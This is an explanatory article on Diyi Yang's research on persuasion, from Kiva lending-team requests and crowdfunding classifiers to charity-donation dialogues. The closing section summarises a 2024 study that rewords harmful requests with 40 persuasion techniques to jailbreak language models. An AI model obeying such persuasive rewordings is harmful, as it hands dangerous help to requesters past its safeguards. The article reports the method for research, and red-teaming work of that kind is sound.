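# Diyi Yang's research on persuasion, from crowdfunding requests to AI safety

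## What makes people lend money when a teammate asks?

Diyi Yang is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies language as social behaviour. According to her Stanford HAI profile, she aims to understand the social aspects of language and build software that takes them into account. With various co-authors, she has studied persuasion in loan requests on the website Kiva, in other crowdfunding appeals (using a neural network, in 2019), and in messages that get language models to give answers their safety training should prevent (in 2024).

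The Kiva study, *Persuading Teammates to Give* (Yang and Kraut, 2017), came first. It examined tens of thousands of messages in which lenders urged their teammates to fund a borrower, and looked for features associated with success. Yang and Kraut chose those features using theories from social psychology that Yang's later studies also draw on.

### Two ways of judging a request

Systematic processing means judging a message by the quality of its arguments. A lender who does this reads what the borrower wants to buy and considers whether it is worth funding. In heuristic processing, people rely on simple cues, such as who sent the message or what others did. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give examples of these rules of thumb, such as that experts know best, that consensus implies correctness, and that a long argument is a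 strong one. They argue that people prefer heuristic processing, which takes less effort, and turn to the arguments when rules of thumb leave them less confident than they want to be, provided they have the time and knowledge to do so.

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken tested the split on students at the University of Massachusetts in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). The students read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. The administrator praised undergraduates in some versions and insulted them in others, and gave either two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Those who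 expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from the same period, has a "central" route through the arguments and a "peripheral" route through surface cues. The two theories differ in detail, but as Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) point out, in both, persuasion can happen in two qualitatively different ways. Yang and Kraut use Chaiken's terms.

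Yang and Kraut took most of their cues from Robert Cialdini, a psychologist whose principles of influence are standard in the field. Reciprocity is the urge to repay a favour, as when Ben funds a borrower Ana recommends because she funded one of his. Liking means Ben lends because he and Ana get on, authority means he follows the team's captain, and social proof means he lends because sixteen teammates already have. A message uses scarcity when it warns that the loan expires in four hours. Commitment is the wish to act in line with an earlier promise, as when a member who has pledged one loan a month makes this month's. Yang and Kraut measured all of these except commitment, and added social identity (the pull of a group one feels part of) and emotional language.

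### How a lending team works

Kiva lets anyone lend $25 or more, interest-free, to a borrower who is usually in a developing country. Many lenders make one loan and never return. To keep them involved, Kiva introduced lending teams in August 2008, groups whose members post messages asking one another to fund a borrower. In *Does Team Competition Increase Pro-Social Lending?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015) explain that lenders can start a team or join any number of them, and can credit each new loan to one of their teams. A public leaderboard ranks the teams by the amount lent. In January 2015 a team of atheists and agnostics was first, ahead of Kiva Christians. Each team also has a members-only forum, and Kiva emails every member a daily summary of its posts.

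A fellow lender, whom Yang and Kraut call the advocate, posts the request, and the borrower takes no part in the conversation. Each request links to the borrower's Kiva page, which has the full story. Many posts add little to the link, and the median request in the analysis was 36 words long.

### Turning principles into variables

Kiva gave Yang and Kraut its lenders' loan histories, team memberships and forum messages up to January 2017. They found 88,596 messages with loan requests, in 1,610 teams. Because one message can link to several loans, the messages contained 252,184 separate requests. For each request, Yang and Kraut measured whether each team member then lent to that borrower.

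Most of the cues could be taken directly from the records or measured with word lists, but the quality of the argument was harder to measure. Yang and Kraut paid workers to rate 1,000 messages from 1 to 3 on how well each showed that the loan was worthwhile and, separately, that the borrower was deserving. On the loan scale, a message that mentioned only the deadline scored 1, one that named the loan's purpose scored 2, and one that also justified the purpose scored 3. Yang and Kraut then trained a regression model to predict these ratings from a message's words, grammar and style, and used it to score all the messages. Because the two scores and the length of the message were correlated, they averaged all three into a single measure of the request's worthiness.

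Almost everyone ignores any given request. Yang and Kraut therefore sampled two non-lenders for each lender, and fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that a member lends, each x is a cue or a control variable, and each b is a weight that the regression estimates. The odds ratio, e to the power b, is the factor by which the odds of lending change when a cue rises by one unit. That unit is one standard deviation for continuous cues and the step from no to yes for yes-or-no cues. An odds ratio below 1 means that lending becomes less likely. In an ordinary logistic regression, sampling by outcome changes b₀ but not the odds ratios, so the two-to-one sample does not distort them. The controls included the lender's past lending, the size of the loan, and the borrower's age, gender and smile, which software estimated from the profile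 picture.

| Cue | Measure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social identity (behaviour) | 1 divided by the number of teams the lender has joined | 1.598 |
| Social identity (wording) | Use of words such as "we" | 0.991, not significant |
| Liking, including reciprocity | Lender and advocate have exchanged messages, or the advocate has funded the lender's requests | 1.352 |
| Authority | Advocate is captain, combined with number of requests posted | 0.795 |
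| Social proof (behaviour) | Advocate has lent to this borrower | 1.047 |
| Social proof (wording) | Message mentions having lent | 0.974 |
| Social proof (others) | Number of teammates who have already lent | 0.941 |
| Scarcity (wording) | Message uses words such as "expire" | 0.964 |
| Scarcity (actual) | How little of the loan's time remains | 0.940 |
| Negative emotion | Words from an emotion list | 1.006, not significant |
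| Worthiness of the request | Rated quality of the case, averaged with length | 0.953 without the other cues; 0.990, not significant, with them |

When an event is very unlikely, a 60% increase in its odds adds little to its probability. On average, 2.4 members lent after a request, in teams that averaged 364 members, so a member's chance of lending was about 0.66%, which is odds of 0.00664 (0.0066 / 0.9934). Multiplying those odds by 1.598, the odds ratio for the importance of the team to the lender, gives 0.0106, a probability of about 1.05%. In a team of 364, lenders would rise from 2.4 to 3.8. The 0.66% baseline is crude because the median team had only 24 members.

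### Ties to people and teams

A tie to the team and a tie to the advocate were the only two cues clearly associated with more lending. A stronger case for the loan's worthiness was associated with 5% lower odds of lending, but the association disappeared once the model included the heuristic cues. Those cues also improved the model's fit far more than worthiness did. When Yang and Kraut added the ten heuristic cues to the controls, the Akaike information criterion (a measure of fit that penalises extra variables, where lower is better) fell by 3,335 points. It fell by 58 when they added worthiness instead. The lender's own habits were a much stronger predictor than either tie, with one standard deviation more in past lending associated with about six times the odds of lending.

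Lenders responded slightly more to advocates who had funded the borrower themselves, and slightly less to those who mentioned having done so. Saying "we" made no difference, while belonging to few other teams was associated with much more lending. Some of these differences are tiny (1.047 against 0.974), and in a sample of 336,193 observations even tiny differences pass a significance test. The evidence that having lent persuades people more than talking about it is therefore suggestive at best.

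Several of Cialdini's principles were associated with less lending instead of more. Yang and Kraut suggest that members tune out captains and frequent posters, but their authority score combines rank with number of posts, so it cannot separate respect for captains from fatigue with frequent posters. Urgent loans may have expired before anyone read about them. A lender who sees that teammates have already lent may conclude that the loan no longer needs help. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, a set of studies on charitable giving, donors who compared charities side by side tended to give more to the one farther from its goal, which supports this explanation.

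How much of this is persuasion is uncertain. The data are correlational, and Yang and Kraut warn against reading them causally. An advocate may write a longer plea because a loan is struggling, which would make good arguments look harmful. Kiva also keeps no record of who read which request, so Yang and Kraut treat every member as having seen every request. This matters most for the two strongest cues. Someone who chats with Ana probably opens her posts, and someone in one team has fewer daily summaries to skim than someone in ten. Both would then lend more often because they were more likely to see the request, even if they used no rule of thumb.

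The measure of argument quality is also weak. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 for the loan and 0.64 for the borrower, so they captured less than half of the variation in those ratings. Noise like this usually pushes an estimate towards zero, so it could hide a modest benefit of good arguments. The effect of message length is also hard to interpret. Yang and Kraut count length as a systematic cue because longer messages tend to hold more evidence, but Chaiken and Ledgerwood list it among the rules of thumb. A regression on behaviour cannot distinguish readers who weighed the evidence from those who used length as a rule of thumb.

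An experiment on the same forums avoids the causal problem, but not the conceptual one. In October 2012 Chen and colleagues joined 536 teams under invented names, made real $25 loans and, in randomly chosen teams, posted about them. Posts that only linked to the borrower and included a line on what the loan was for had no detectable effect on lending. Posts that also set a goal of improving the team's rank led to about a quarter of a loan more per member over the next two weeks than in teams with no post, but over thirty days the difference was gone. So forum posts can cause lending, and adding an appeal to the team's standing had an effect that a reason for the loan alone did not. However, the reason was very short, and Chen and colleagues note that active teams were used to much richer messages.

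The case for giving matters more in other settings. Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014), in *How to Ask for a Favor*, studied 5,728 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for a free pizza. About a quarter of the requests succeeded. Requests did better when they told a clear story of need or backed it with a picture, such as a screenshot of an empty bank account. Donors there had little to go on besides the post, whereas Kiva lenders could click through to the borrower's page.

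### When the one asking is an AI

Recent experiments make the poor performance of arguments on Kiva seem even stranger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people chat by text with either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and the AI by 21.3.

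In earlier experiments on political opinions, the same team traced the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it gave. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. Across human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

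The researchers tested how information affects opinions, but donating is an action, so the charity result does not follow from theirs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt telling the AI to pack its messages with facts about the issue was the best of eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the approaches. For Save the Children, the AI had instructions to give narrower facts, about what a donation achieves. Participants also rated it above the canvassers on six other mechanisms, including help with planning the donation and gradual steps towards commitment. Facts may have helped, but the experiment cannot show that they accounted for most of the effect.

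A large effect of information also doesn't prove that people weighed it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may take a large number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would be heuristic processing by Chaiken's definition. False claims persuaded people as well as true ones did, which fits this explanation but fits equally well if people thought hard about the claims and had no way to check them.

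Chaiken's experiment helps interpret the differences between the settings. A participant in a paid chat has to keep replying for about ten minutes, which resembles the position of her students who expected a discussion and were persuaded more by six arguments than by two. A Kiva member skimming an email summary is closer to the students with nothing at stake, who went by whether they liked the speaker. The amount of information also differs, since a single AI message in the opinion experiments was about eight times as long as the median Kiva request. Kiva's data provide little evidence about the effect of 37 claims, because hardly any advocate made that many. A forum post also can't answer a reader's particular doubt as a live partner can.

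On Kiva, ties between people were the strongest factor after the lender's habits and the tie to the team. They couldn't matter in the chats because everyone there was a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A teammate with a history of shared loans is that kind of persuader.

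## How did the 2019 model find persuasive strategies in crowdfunding requests?

Yang and Kraut measured most wording cues with word lists, which miss any appeal that avoids the listed words. People can spot such appeals, but paying them to label every sentence in tens of thousands of messages is expensive. Kiva already records how many teammates lent after each message. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Let’s Make Your Request More Persuasive*, built a neural network that learns from both sentence labels and lender counts. People labelled the sentences of a small set of messages with persuasion strategies, while a much larger set had only a document-level label, the number of lenders. This is semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training examples have the labels that the model must predict.

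Yang and colleagues took the idea from computer vision, where a label for a whole image can help a model locate the objects in it. As far as they knew, its use on language was new, but it had close precedents in sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative. In *Semi-supervised latent variable models for sentence-level sentiment analysis*, Täckström and McDonald (2011) combined 240 reviews with sentence labels and 143,580 with only a rating. Their best model classified 59.1% of sentences correctly, compared with 54.6% for a model trained on the labelled reviews alone and 53.5% for one trained on ratings alone. In *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, Angelidis and Lapata (2017) trained a neural network to classify the sentiment of sentences using ratings alone.

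Persuasive strategies are harder to identify than sentiment. A five-star review probably consists mostly of positive sentences, but a message that attracted ten lenders could contain any strategy. The number of lenders helps identify strategies only to the extent that some are associated with more lending than others. Without sentence labels, a model could at best group sentences by the amount of lending associated with them, and those groups might not match anything a psychologist would recognise.

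### Six strategies

Advocates use scarcity when they stress a limit, for example by warning that a loan expires in 35 minutes. They use emotion to try to move the reader, for example by describing a photograph of a widow holding one of her children in front of her humble home. In a commitment sentence, they say they have already lent. They use social identity when they appeal to the group, as in recommending a bakery loan to teammates who love bread. Concreteness means giving facts, for example that the borrower wants a septic tank and still needs $825. Impact means describing the good the loan would do, such as how growing organic rice would help a mother educate her daughter.

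The label "commitment" can mislead because here it covers advocates who mention their own loans, whereas Cialdini's principle is that people act in line with their own earlier promises. Yang and Kraut had measured the same thing but classified it as social proof.

Yang and colleagues left out reciprocity and authority because they found too few examples in the messages. Yang and Kraut had noted that offers of a favour in return are unlikely on Kiva, since the person asking is not the borrower. Yang and Kraut had measured both strategies using Kiva's records, which are not available to a model that takes only the message text as input.

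The model assumes that each sentence uses one strategy, but the strategies can be hard to tell apart. In one of the paper's examples of concreteness, a borrower is 51% funded and needs $825. Elsewhere, the paper uses nearly the same sentence, with "in 3 days" added, as an example of scarcity.

### Labelling the messages

Yang and colleagues started with 41,666 forum messages that linked to a loan. They sampled 200 messages of each length from one to six sentences, 1,200 in all, and had two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label each sentence. The workers agreed moderately well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.524 (1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers kept only the 2,898 sentences that both workers labeled the same way.

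A sample of that design should contain 4,200 sentences, so the workers apparently disagreed on almost a third. The sentences they agreed on are the clearer ones, so a model's accuracy on them is probably higher than it would be on Kiva messages in general.

### From words to lenders

The model first turns the words of each sentence into a guess about its strategy. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that reads text in order and updates a running summary, produces a vector hⱼ for each word that reflects the words before it. The model then gives each word an attention weight αⱼ, a learned number for how much it counts, and adds up the vectors in those proportions:

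αⱼ = exp(uⱼ · c) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · c)

s = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

Here uⱼ is a transformed version of hⱼ, and c is a vector, learned in training, that picks out words typical of the strategies. The weights in a sentence add up to 1, and s represents the whole sentence. A softmax function converts s into seven probabilities that also add up to 1, one for each strategy and one for "other":

p = softmax(Ws + b)

A sentence such as "Only four hours left!" might get 0.8 for scarcity, with the remaining 0.2 spread over the other six categories.

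A second GRU then processes these sets of seven probabilities sentence by sentence. A second attention layer weights the sentences and combines them into a vector for the message. The model uses this vector to predict the natural logarithm of the number of lenders.

The second GRU does not receive the words, so the text can affect the model's lending prediction only through the strategies it predicts. During training, an error in the predicted number of lenders therefore changes how the model labels sentences, even in messages that nobody has labelled. Täckström and McDonald had put the same restriction on their model of reviews, because a model that can predict the rating directly from the words can do so without labelling the sentences correctly.

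Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = γ Σ (y − ŷ)² over labelled messages + (1 − γ) Σ (y − ŷ)² over unlabelled messages − β Σ g log p

The first two terms are squared errors, where y is the actual log number of lenders and ŷ is the prediction. The third is the cross-entropy, summed over the labelled sentences, where g is 1 for the strategy the workers chose and 0 for the others. If the workers chose scarcity and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the penalty before weighting is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. The weight γ is the share of labelled messages in each batch of training data, and Yang and colleagues set β to 10 after trying five values. The formula in their paper has an extra minus sign in the cross-entropy term, which would lower the loss when the model labels sentences wrongly. This appears to be a typo, since a model trained that way would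 be very unlikely to reach the accuracy they report.

One of the paper's examples is a six-sentence message about Rosa, who sells fruit juice. The model labels the opening sentence, which gives the days left and the $3,475 still needed, as scarcity, with most weight on words such as "days" and "left". It labels two sentences about her business as concreteness, two about what the loan would achieve as impact, and a closing thank-you as "other". It predicts 2.56, the natural log of about 13 lenders. For a message about a caterer with one day left to raise $775, it predicts 1.75, or about six lenders. The model labels none of that message's sentences as impact and four as concreteness, including one that says only that the borrower is enterprising and has dreams.

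The model's predictions are typically off by a factor of about 2.8 (1.04 on the log scale), so a prediction of 13 lenders is compatible with anything from about 5 to 37.

### How accurate were the labels?

Yang and colleagues tested several models on 305 sentences from 70 messages. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances precision and recall and counts every category equally.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Typical error in log lenders |
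|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (support vector machine) | 34.7% | 0.229 | |
| Plain GRU, sentence labels only | 51.8% | 0.479 | |
| GRU reading in both directions | 52.1% | 0.440 | |
| Hierarchical model, labelled messages only | 48.2% | 0.432 | 1.15 |
| The same with unlabelled messages | 56.1% | 0.513 | 1.05 |
| The same with attention | 56.9% | 0.518 | 1.04 |
| The same with facts about the team and loan | 55.2% | 0.513 | 0.87 |

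The word-count model is a weak baseline. Its average recall across the seven categories was 0.167, barely above the 0.143 a model would get by giving every sentence the same label.

Adding 40,466 unlabelled messages raised the hierarchical model's accuracy by 7.9 points. Yang and colleagues describe this as a 16.4% improvement, which is relative to the starting accuracy of 48.2%. Without those messages, the more complicated hierarchical model was less accurate than the plain GRU, which ignores lenders. Part of the gain therefore only closed that gap, and the final model was 4.3 points more accurate than the plain GRU.

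A 4.3-point difference on 305 sentences amounts to 13 sentences. The standard error of an accuracy of 56.9% is √(0.569 × 0.431 / 305), or about 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 62% that includes the plain GRU's score. The interval should be wider, because sentences from the same message tend to resemble one another.

All the models labelled the same sentences, so a fairer test counts only the sentences that one model got right and the other got wrong. A lead of 13 would be significant at the 5% level if there were at most about 44 such sentences, but the paper does not give the number. The lead of 24 over the hierarchical model without unlabelled data is safer, since it would be significant with up to 150. Attention added only two or three correct labels. The paper marks this gain as significant, but even if attention had corrected three labels and introduced no errors,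 a result that lopsided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The significance test may have compared repeated training runs instead, which would show that the gain is stable on these 305 sentences but not that it would hold on new ones.

A later re-test fits the cautious reading. *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies* (Chen and Yang, 2021) compared the 2019 model with a plain network. The two performed about equally when they had all the labels, but the 2019 model scored three points higher in macro F1 when they had only 20 labelled messages.

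The last row of the table shows that little of the variation in lending comes from wording. Adding facts such as team size and loan size to the model's input reduced its error in predicting lenders from 1.04 to 0.87, while its accuracy on strategies fell slightly. That drop is within sampling error, but we would also expect it from the bottleneck, because the added facts let the model predict lending without the strategies.

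### Which strategies go with success?

Yang and colleagues next used their model to label the remaining Kiva messages. They scored each message on each of the six strategies, using the highest probability that any of its sentences received. They then used a linear regression to relate the scores to lending, controlling for loan size and for the team's size, past lending and forum activity. They also applied the model to 5,671 of the pizza requests that Althoff and colleagues had collected from Reddit, and ran a logistic regression on whether the writer got a pizza.

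| Strategy | Kiva (standardised coefficient) | Pizza requests (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Social identity | 0.087 | 1.104 |
| Concreteness | 0.041 | 1.111 |
| Emotion | 0.030 | 1.145 |
| Impact | 0.024 | 1.084 |
| Commitment | −0.015 | 1.062, not significant |
| Scarcity | −0.076 | 1.118 |

Identity, concreteness, emotion and impact were associated with more success on both sites (a coefficient above 0 on Kiva and an odds ratio above 1 on Reddit). The associations are small. About 24.6% of pizza requests succeeded, and multiplying the odds of success by 1.118 raises that to 26.7%. On Kiva, adding the six scores raised the adjusted R-squared, the share of variation in lending that the regression accounts for, from 0.152 to 0.170. That is an additional 1.8% of the variation, which the paper reports as an 11.8% improvement because it is measured relative to 0.152.

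Wording may matter little compared with the team and the loan. Labelling errors could also hide part of its effect, since this model mislabelled more than four in ten test sentences. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random errors in a predictor shrink its estimated slope. Errors that follow a pattern are more troublesome because they can push the estimate in either direction. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) warn that treating machine-made labels as correct can seriously bias a regression, even when the labels are over 90% accurate.

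Another problem could instead make the strategies look more important than they are. The model learned its strategy scores partly by predicting lenders, and the Kiva regression then tested those scores on the same messages and lenders. To avoid this problem, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends developing a measure on one part of the data and testing it on another. The pizza regression doesn't have this problem because the model had never seen who got a pizza. However, Yang and colleagues don't report checking whether labels learned on Kiva were accurate on Reddit.

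Neither regression controls for the length of the message. A longer message has more sentences, so it's more likely that at least one will score highly on any given strategy. Althoff and colleagues had found that requests had about 35% higher odds of getting a pizza for every extra 100 words. All six odds ratios on Reddit are above 1, as length alone would produce. Length cannot explain the Kiva results as easily, because two of the coefficients there are negative.

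The labels may also not measure what their names suggest. The model's top words for emotion include "thanks", "please" and "help". In the pizza data, Althoff and colleagues had found that gratitude was associated with success but strong positive or negative feeling was not, so the model's result for emotion may largely reflect gratitude.

### Why scarcity got attention but went with less lending

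Yang and colleagues also compared the attention weights of sentences in messages of two or three sentences. Sentences that used scarcity, identity or impact tended to get more weight than those that used emotion, commitment or concreteness. The team interprets these weights as a sign of which strategies matter more for success, yet scarcity has a clearly negative coefficient.

The two results are compatible because an attention weight determines only how much a sentence contributes to the prediction. Later layers determine whether that contribution raises or lowers the predicted number of lenders. If urgent messages reliably attract few lenders, giving urgent sentences a lot of weight can improve the model's predictions.

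Attention is doubtful even as a measure of importance. Concreteness and emotion have lower attention weights than impact but larger coefficients. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found across a range of language tasks that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and were somewhat less critical, calling attention a noisy indicator of importance.

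Urgency probably has opposite effects on the two sites because it means different things on each. On Kiva it describes the loan. Yang and colleagues suggest that urgent loans did worse there because some expired before members read them, and because members thought a small contribution could not close a large gap in time. Neither explanation applies on Reddit, where one donor can meet the whole request. Urgency there also often signals need. The model's top words for scarcity include "now", "days" and "left", and people who are out of money until payday use similar language. Althoff and colleagues' word list for stories about lack of money includes "now", "day", "until" and "tonight", and requests that used the listed words heavily did better.

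### Identity and the word "we"

Social identity has the largest coefficient on Kiva, whereas Yang and Kraut had found that words such as "we" made no difference. The two studies measured different things, since appeals to the team don't always coincide with the word "we". The sentence about bread lovers almost makes such an appeal without it. In the message about Rosa, the model labelled "We can do this!" together with the sentence after it as concreteness.

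Yang and colleagues' regression also differs in that it predicted the number of lenders per message rather than each member's decision, so it had no controls for a member's own habits and ties. A close-knit team may both write more about itself and lend more, and the extra lending would then appear as an effect of the wording. The model's top words for identity include "captain", "promotion", "shall" and "spirits", which look more like the habits of a few teams than like appeals to identity in general. If those teams were also generous, the coefficient for identity would partly measure their generosity.

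In the 2012 field experiment on Kiva's forums, posts about improving the team's rank raised lending for a couple of weeks, which gives some independent support for appeals to the team. But those posts also set the team a goal, which the identity label doesn't require.

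## How did Yang's persuasion work reach AI safety research?

Yang and colleagues' 2019 regressions did not account for sentence order, so a message that opened with its deadline counted the same as one that closed with it. The researchers had also chosen their six strategies to fit a single site, Kiva. Over the next two years, Yang's group, then at Georgia Tech, worked on both limitations. One of the resulting papers, by Chen and Yang, was later a source for the list of persuasion techniques that Yang and five co-authors used on language models.

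### Does the order of strategies matter?

*Examining the Ordering of Rhetorical Strategies in Persuasive Requests* (Shaikh, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied 49,855 posts on r/Borrow, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for loans and repay them with interest. Of these posts, 48.5% led to a loan. Four research assistants labelled the sentences in 1,700 posts by strategy. The team adapted the 2019 list of strategies, keeping concreteness and impact and adding politeness, credibility and reciprocity, which here means a promise to repay.

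The researchers then trained a neural network to predict which posts would succeed. They used its attention weights to find the three consecutive sentences it weighted most heavily in each post, and calculated a success rate for each sequence of strategies. Posts that ended with two polite sentences succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 31% for posts with three concrete sentences in a row.

These two sequences differ in their mix of sentence types as well as their order, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of order. Two of the least successful sequences allow a better comparison because both contain two concrete sentences and one about impact. The success rate was 34% with the impact sentence in the middle and 27% with it at the end. This seven-point gap is far smaller than the 51-point gap between politeness and concreteness. Reading the sentences in order also helped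 the network little. Its macro F1 for predicting success was 0.61, compared with 0.60 for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that usually ignores word order.

Shaikh and colleagues also edited 974 of the least persuasive posts and had the network predict the results, without showing the edited posts to lenders. Adding a polite ending left the average predicted success rate at 11%, while deleting the weak sequence raised it to 43%. They interpret this as a sign that a bad sequence seriously harms a request while a good one does little to help. But the prediction may simply have moved back towards the overall rate of 48.5%, because the three key sentences held 98% of the network's attention on average, and deleting them removed most of what it had used to predict failure.

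Concreteness had been associated with more success on both Kiva and the pizza forum, but it did badly on r/Borrow. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that this was because concrete sentences there were mostly demands. If so, the same label covers different behaviour on different sites, which makes it harder to compile a general list of persuasive strategies.

### Eight strategies for three sites

Chen and Yang wanted such a list, so they merged the 2019 strategies with those from several other studies and arrived at eight. In their scheme, commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity appeal to heuristic processing, while credibility, evidence and impact require systematic processing. Evidence is largely the earlier concreteness strategy, renamed. They dropped social identity, although it had the largest coefficient on Kiva in the 2019 study.

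Classifying credibility as systematic is questionable, because trusting experts is one of Chaiken and Ledgerwood's examples of a rule of thumb, and Yang and Kraut had counted authority as a heuristic cue. Chen and Yang's examples of credibility include an offer to provide documents and a borrower's record of repaying two loans. A reader could examine either as evidence or take it as a reason not to look further.

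The corpus covers 40,466 posts from Kiva, 18,026 pizza requests and the same 49,855 posts from r/Borrow. The labellers agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.54 on Kiva and just over 0.6 on the Reddit forums. Chen and Yang moved strategies that were rare on a site into "other", which left only evidence, impact and politeness as separate categories on all three sites. They trained and tested their models on each site separately, so their results show that people can apply the list to three sites but don't show whether a model trained on one site would recognise the strategies on another.

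Their model assumes that a sentence has two ingredients, its content and its strategy:

p(s, z, y) = p(s | z, y) p(z) p(y)

Here s is the sentence, y is its strategy, and z is a list of numbers meant to capture its content. The formula describes writing as choosing content and strategy independently, then finding words that fit both. For a bakery loan, the "impact" strategy might lead to a sentence about feeding the baker's children, and "scarcity" to one about the loan expiring tonight.

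During training, one network predicts a sentence's strategy, another infers its content, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from the two. A wrong strategy tends to make the sentence harder to reconstruct, so the model can learn from unlabelled sentences. Another network uses the contents and strategies of all the sentences in a message to predict whether the request succeeded. Shaikh and colleagues had separated content from strategy in the same way.

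Chen and Yang combined this design with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The table shows macro F1 for labelling sentences after training with 20 labelled messages and with the full labelled training set.

| Site | Labelled messages | Plain LSTM | 2019 model | BERT alone | Chen and Yang's model with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva | 20 | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.286 | 0.342 |
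| Kiva | All | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Pizza requests | 20 | 0.285 | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.410 |
| Pizza requests | All | 0.478 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 0.583 |
| Reddit loans | 20 | 0.534 | 0.537 | 0.567 | 0.626 |
| Reddit loans | All | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.759 |

The new model was the best in every row, and its advantage over BERT was largest on the pizza requests with 20 labelled messages. The LSTM, a standard network for reading text in order, learned only from the labelled sentences. When both had all the labels, it nearly tied with the 2019 model on Kiva and the two Reddit forums.

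Chen and Yang's results offer little support for the 2019 idea that lender counts help a model identify strategies. They compared two versions of their model without BERT, one that only rebuilt sentences and one that also predicted whether requests succeeded. Across the three sites and four amounts of labelled data, adding the prediction changed macro F1 by between −0.003 and +0.007, so most of the benefit of the unlabelled messages came from rebuilding their sentences. The model's design may partly explain the small effect. It lacks the 2019 model's bottleneck, so the text can affect the prediction through its content as well as its strategies, and the prediction depends less on identifying the strategies correctly.

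When Chen and Yang added attention to the network that predicts success, content received more weight than strategy on all three sites. They conclude that what a request says matters more than its persuasion strategies, though good strategies can still help. That is plausible, but the comparison favors content, because a strategy is one of at most seven labels, while the content vector can hold almost anything about a sentence, including traces of its strategy.

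The network was also poor at predicting success. It correctly predicted the outcome of 67.8% of pizza requests, but always guessing failure would probably have done slightly better, since 69.9% of all the requests in the corpus failed. On the Reddit loans it was right 57.5% of the time, compared with about 51.5% for always guessing failure. Because the network predicted so poorly, its attention weights are weak evidence about what persuades people.

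### From posts to conversations

Weiyan Shi and Jingwen Zhang, who later wrote the 2024 paper with Yang, first studied persuasion in conversations. Both were at the University of California, Davis, when Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, collected 1,017 online conversations between paid workers. In each pair, one worker tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The researchers assigned the roles at random and gave the persuaders tips on strategies, along with example sentences. The other workers knew only that they would be discussing a charity.

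About 54% of the workers who were asked to donate did so. The study had no comparison group without a conversation, so it cannot show how many would have donated anyway. It mainly produced the conversations themselves and a list of ten persuasion strategies, which four research assistants used to label 300 of the conversations.

Seven of the strategies are appeals, such as those to logic, emotion and credibility. In self-modeling, persuaders say that they will donate too, which is close to what Yang and colleagues had called commitment. Three strategies are questions, such as whether the listener has heard of the charity or has children, and they help the persuader find out what might move that listener. Foot-in-the-door, asking for a little and then for more, also relies on the listener's reply. An advocate on Kiva who posts one message for a whole team can't use questions or foot-in-the-door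 very well.

Persuaders also used credibility appeals more often near the beginning of conversations, logic and emotion in the middle, and practical information about how to donate towards the end. This pattern doesn't show which order worked best.

The two lines of research drew on each other from the start. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang and colleagues name the 2019 crowdfunding model among the work that inspired them, and Chen and Yang used the strategies from that paper when they compiled their own eight. But Wang and colleagues had the different goal of building a system that could persuade people. Shi (2025), in *Persuasion for Social Good*, describes a later experiment in which a chatbot asked people to donate, and they were more likely to do so when they thought it was human.

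### Forty techniques

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) used persuasion on language models. They compiled 40 persuasion techniques and used them to reword harmful requests that a model would normally refuse. They report grouping the techniques into 13 broader strategies, but their table lists 15, of which 12 are ethical (31 techniques) and three are unethical (nine techniques).

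Each technique comes with a definition and an example of persuading someone to quit smoking, such as mentioning the risk of lung cancer for logical appeal. These serve as instructions for a language model to write new sentences, whereas people used the crowdfunding lists to label existing ones.

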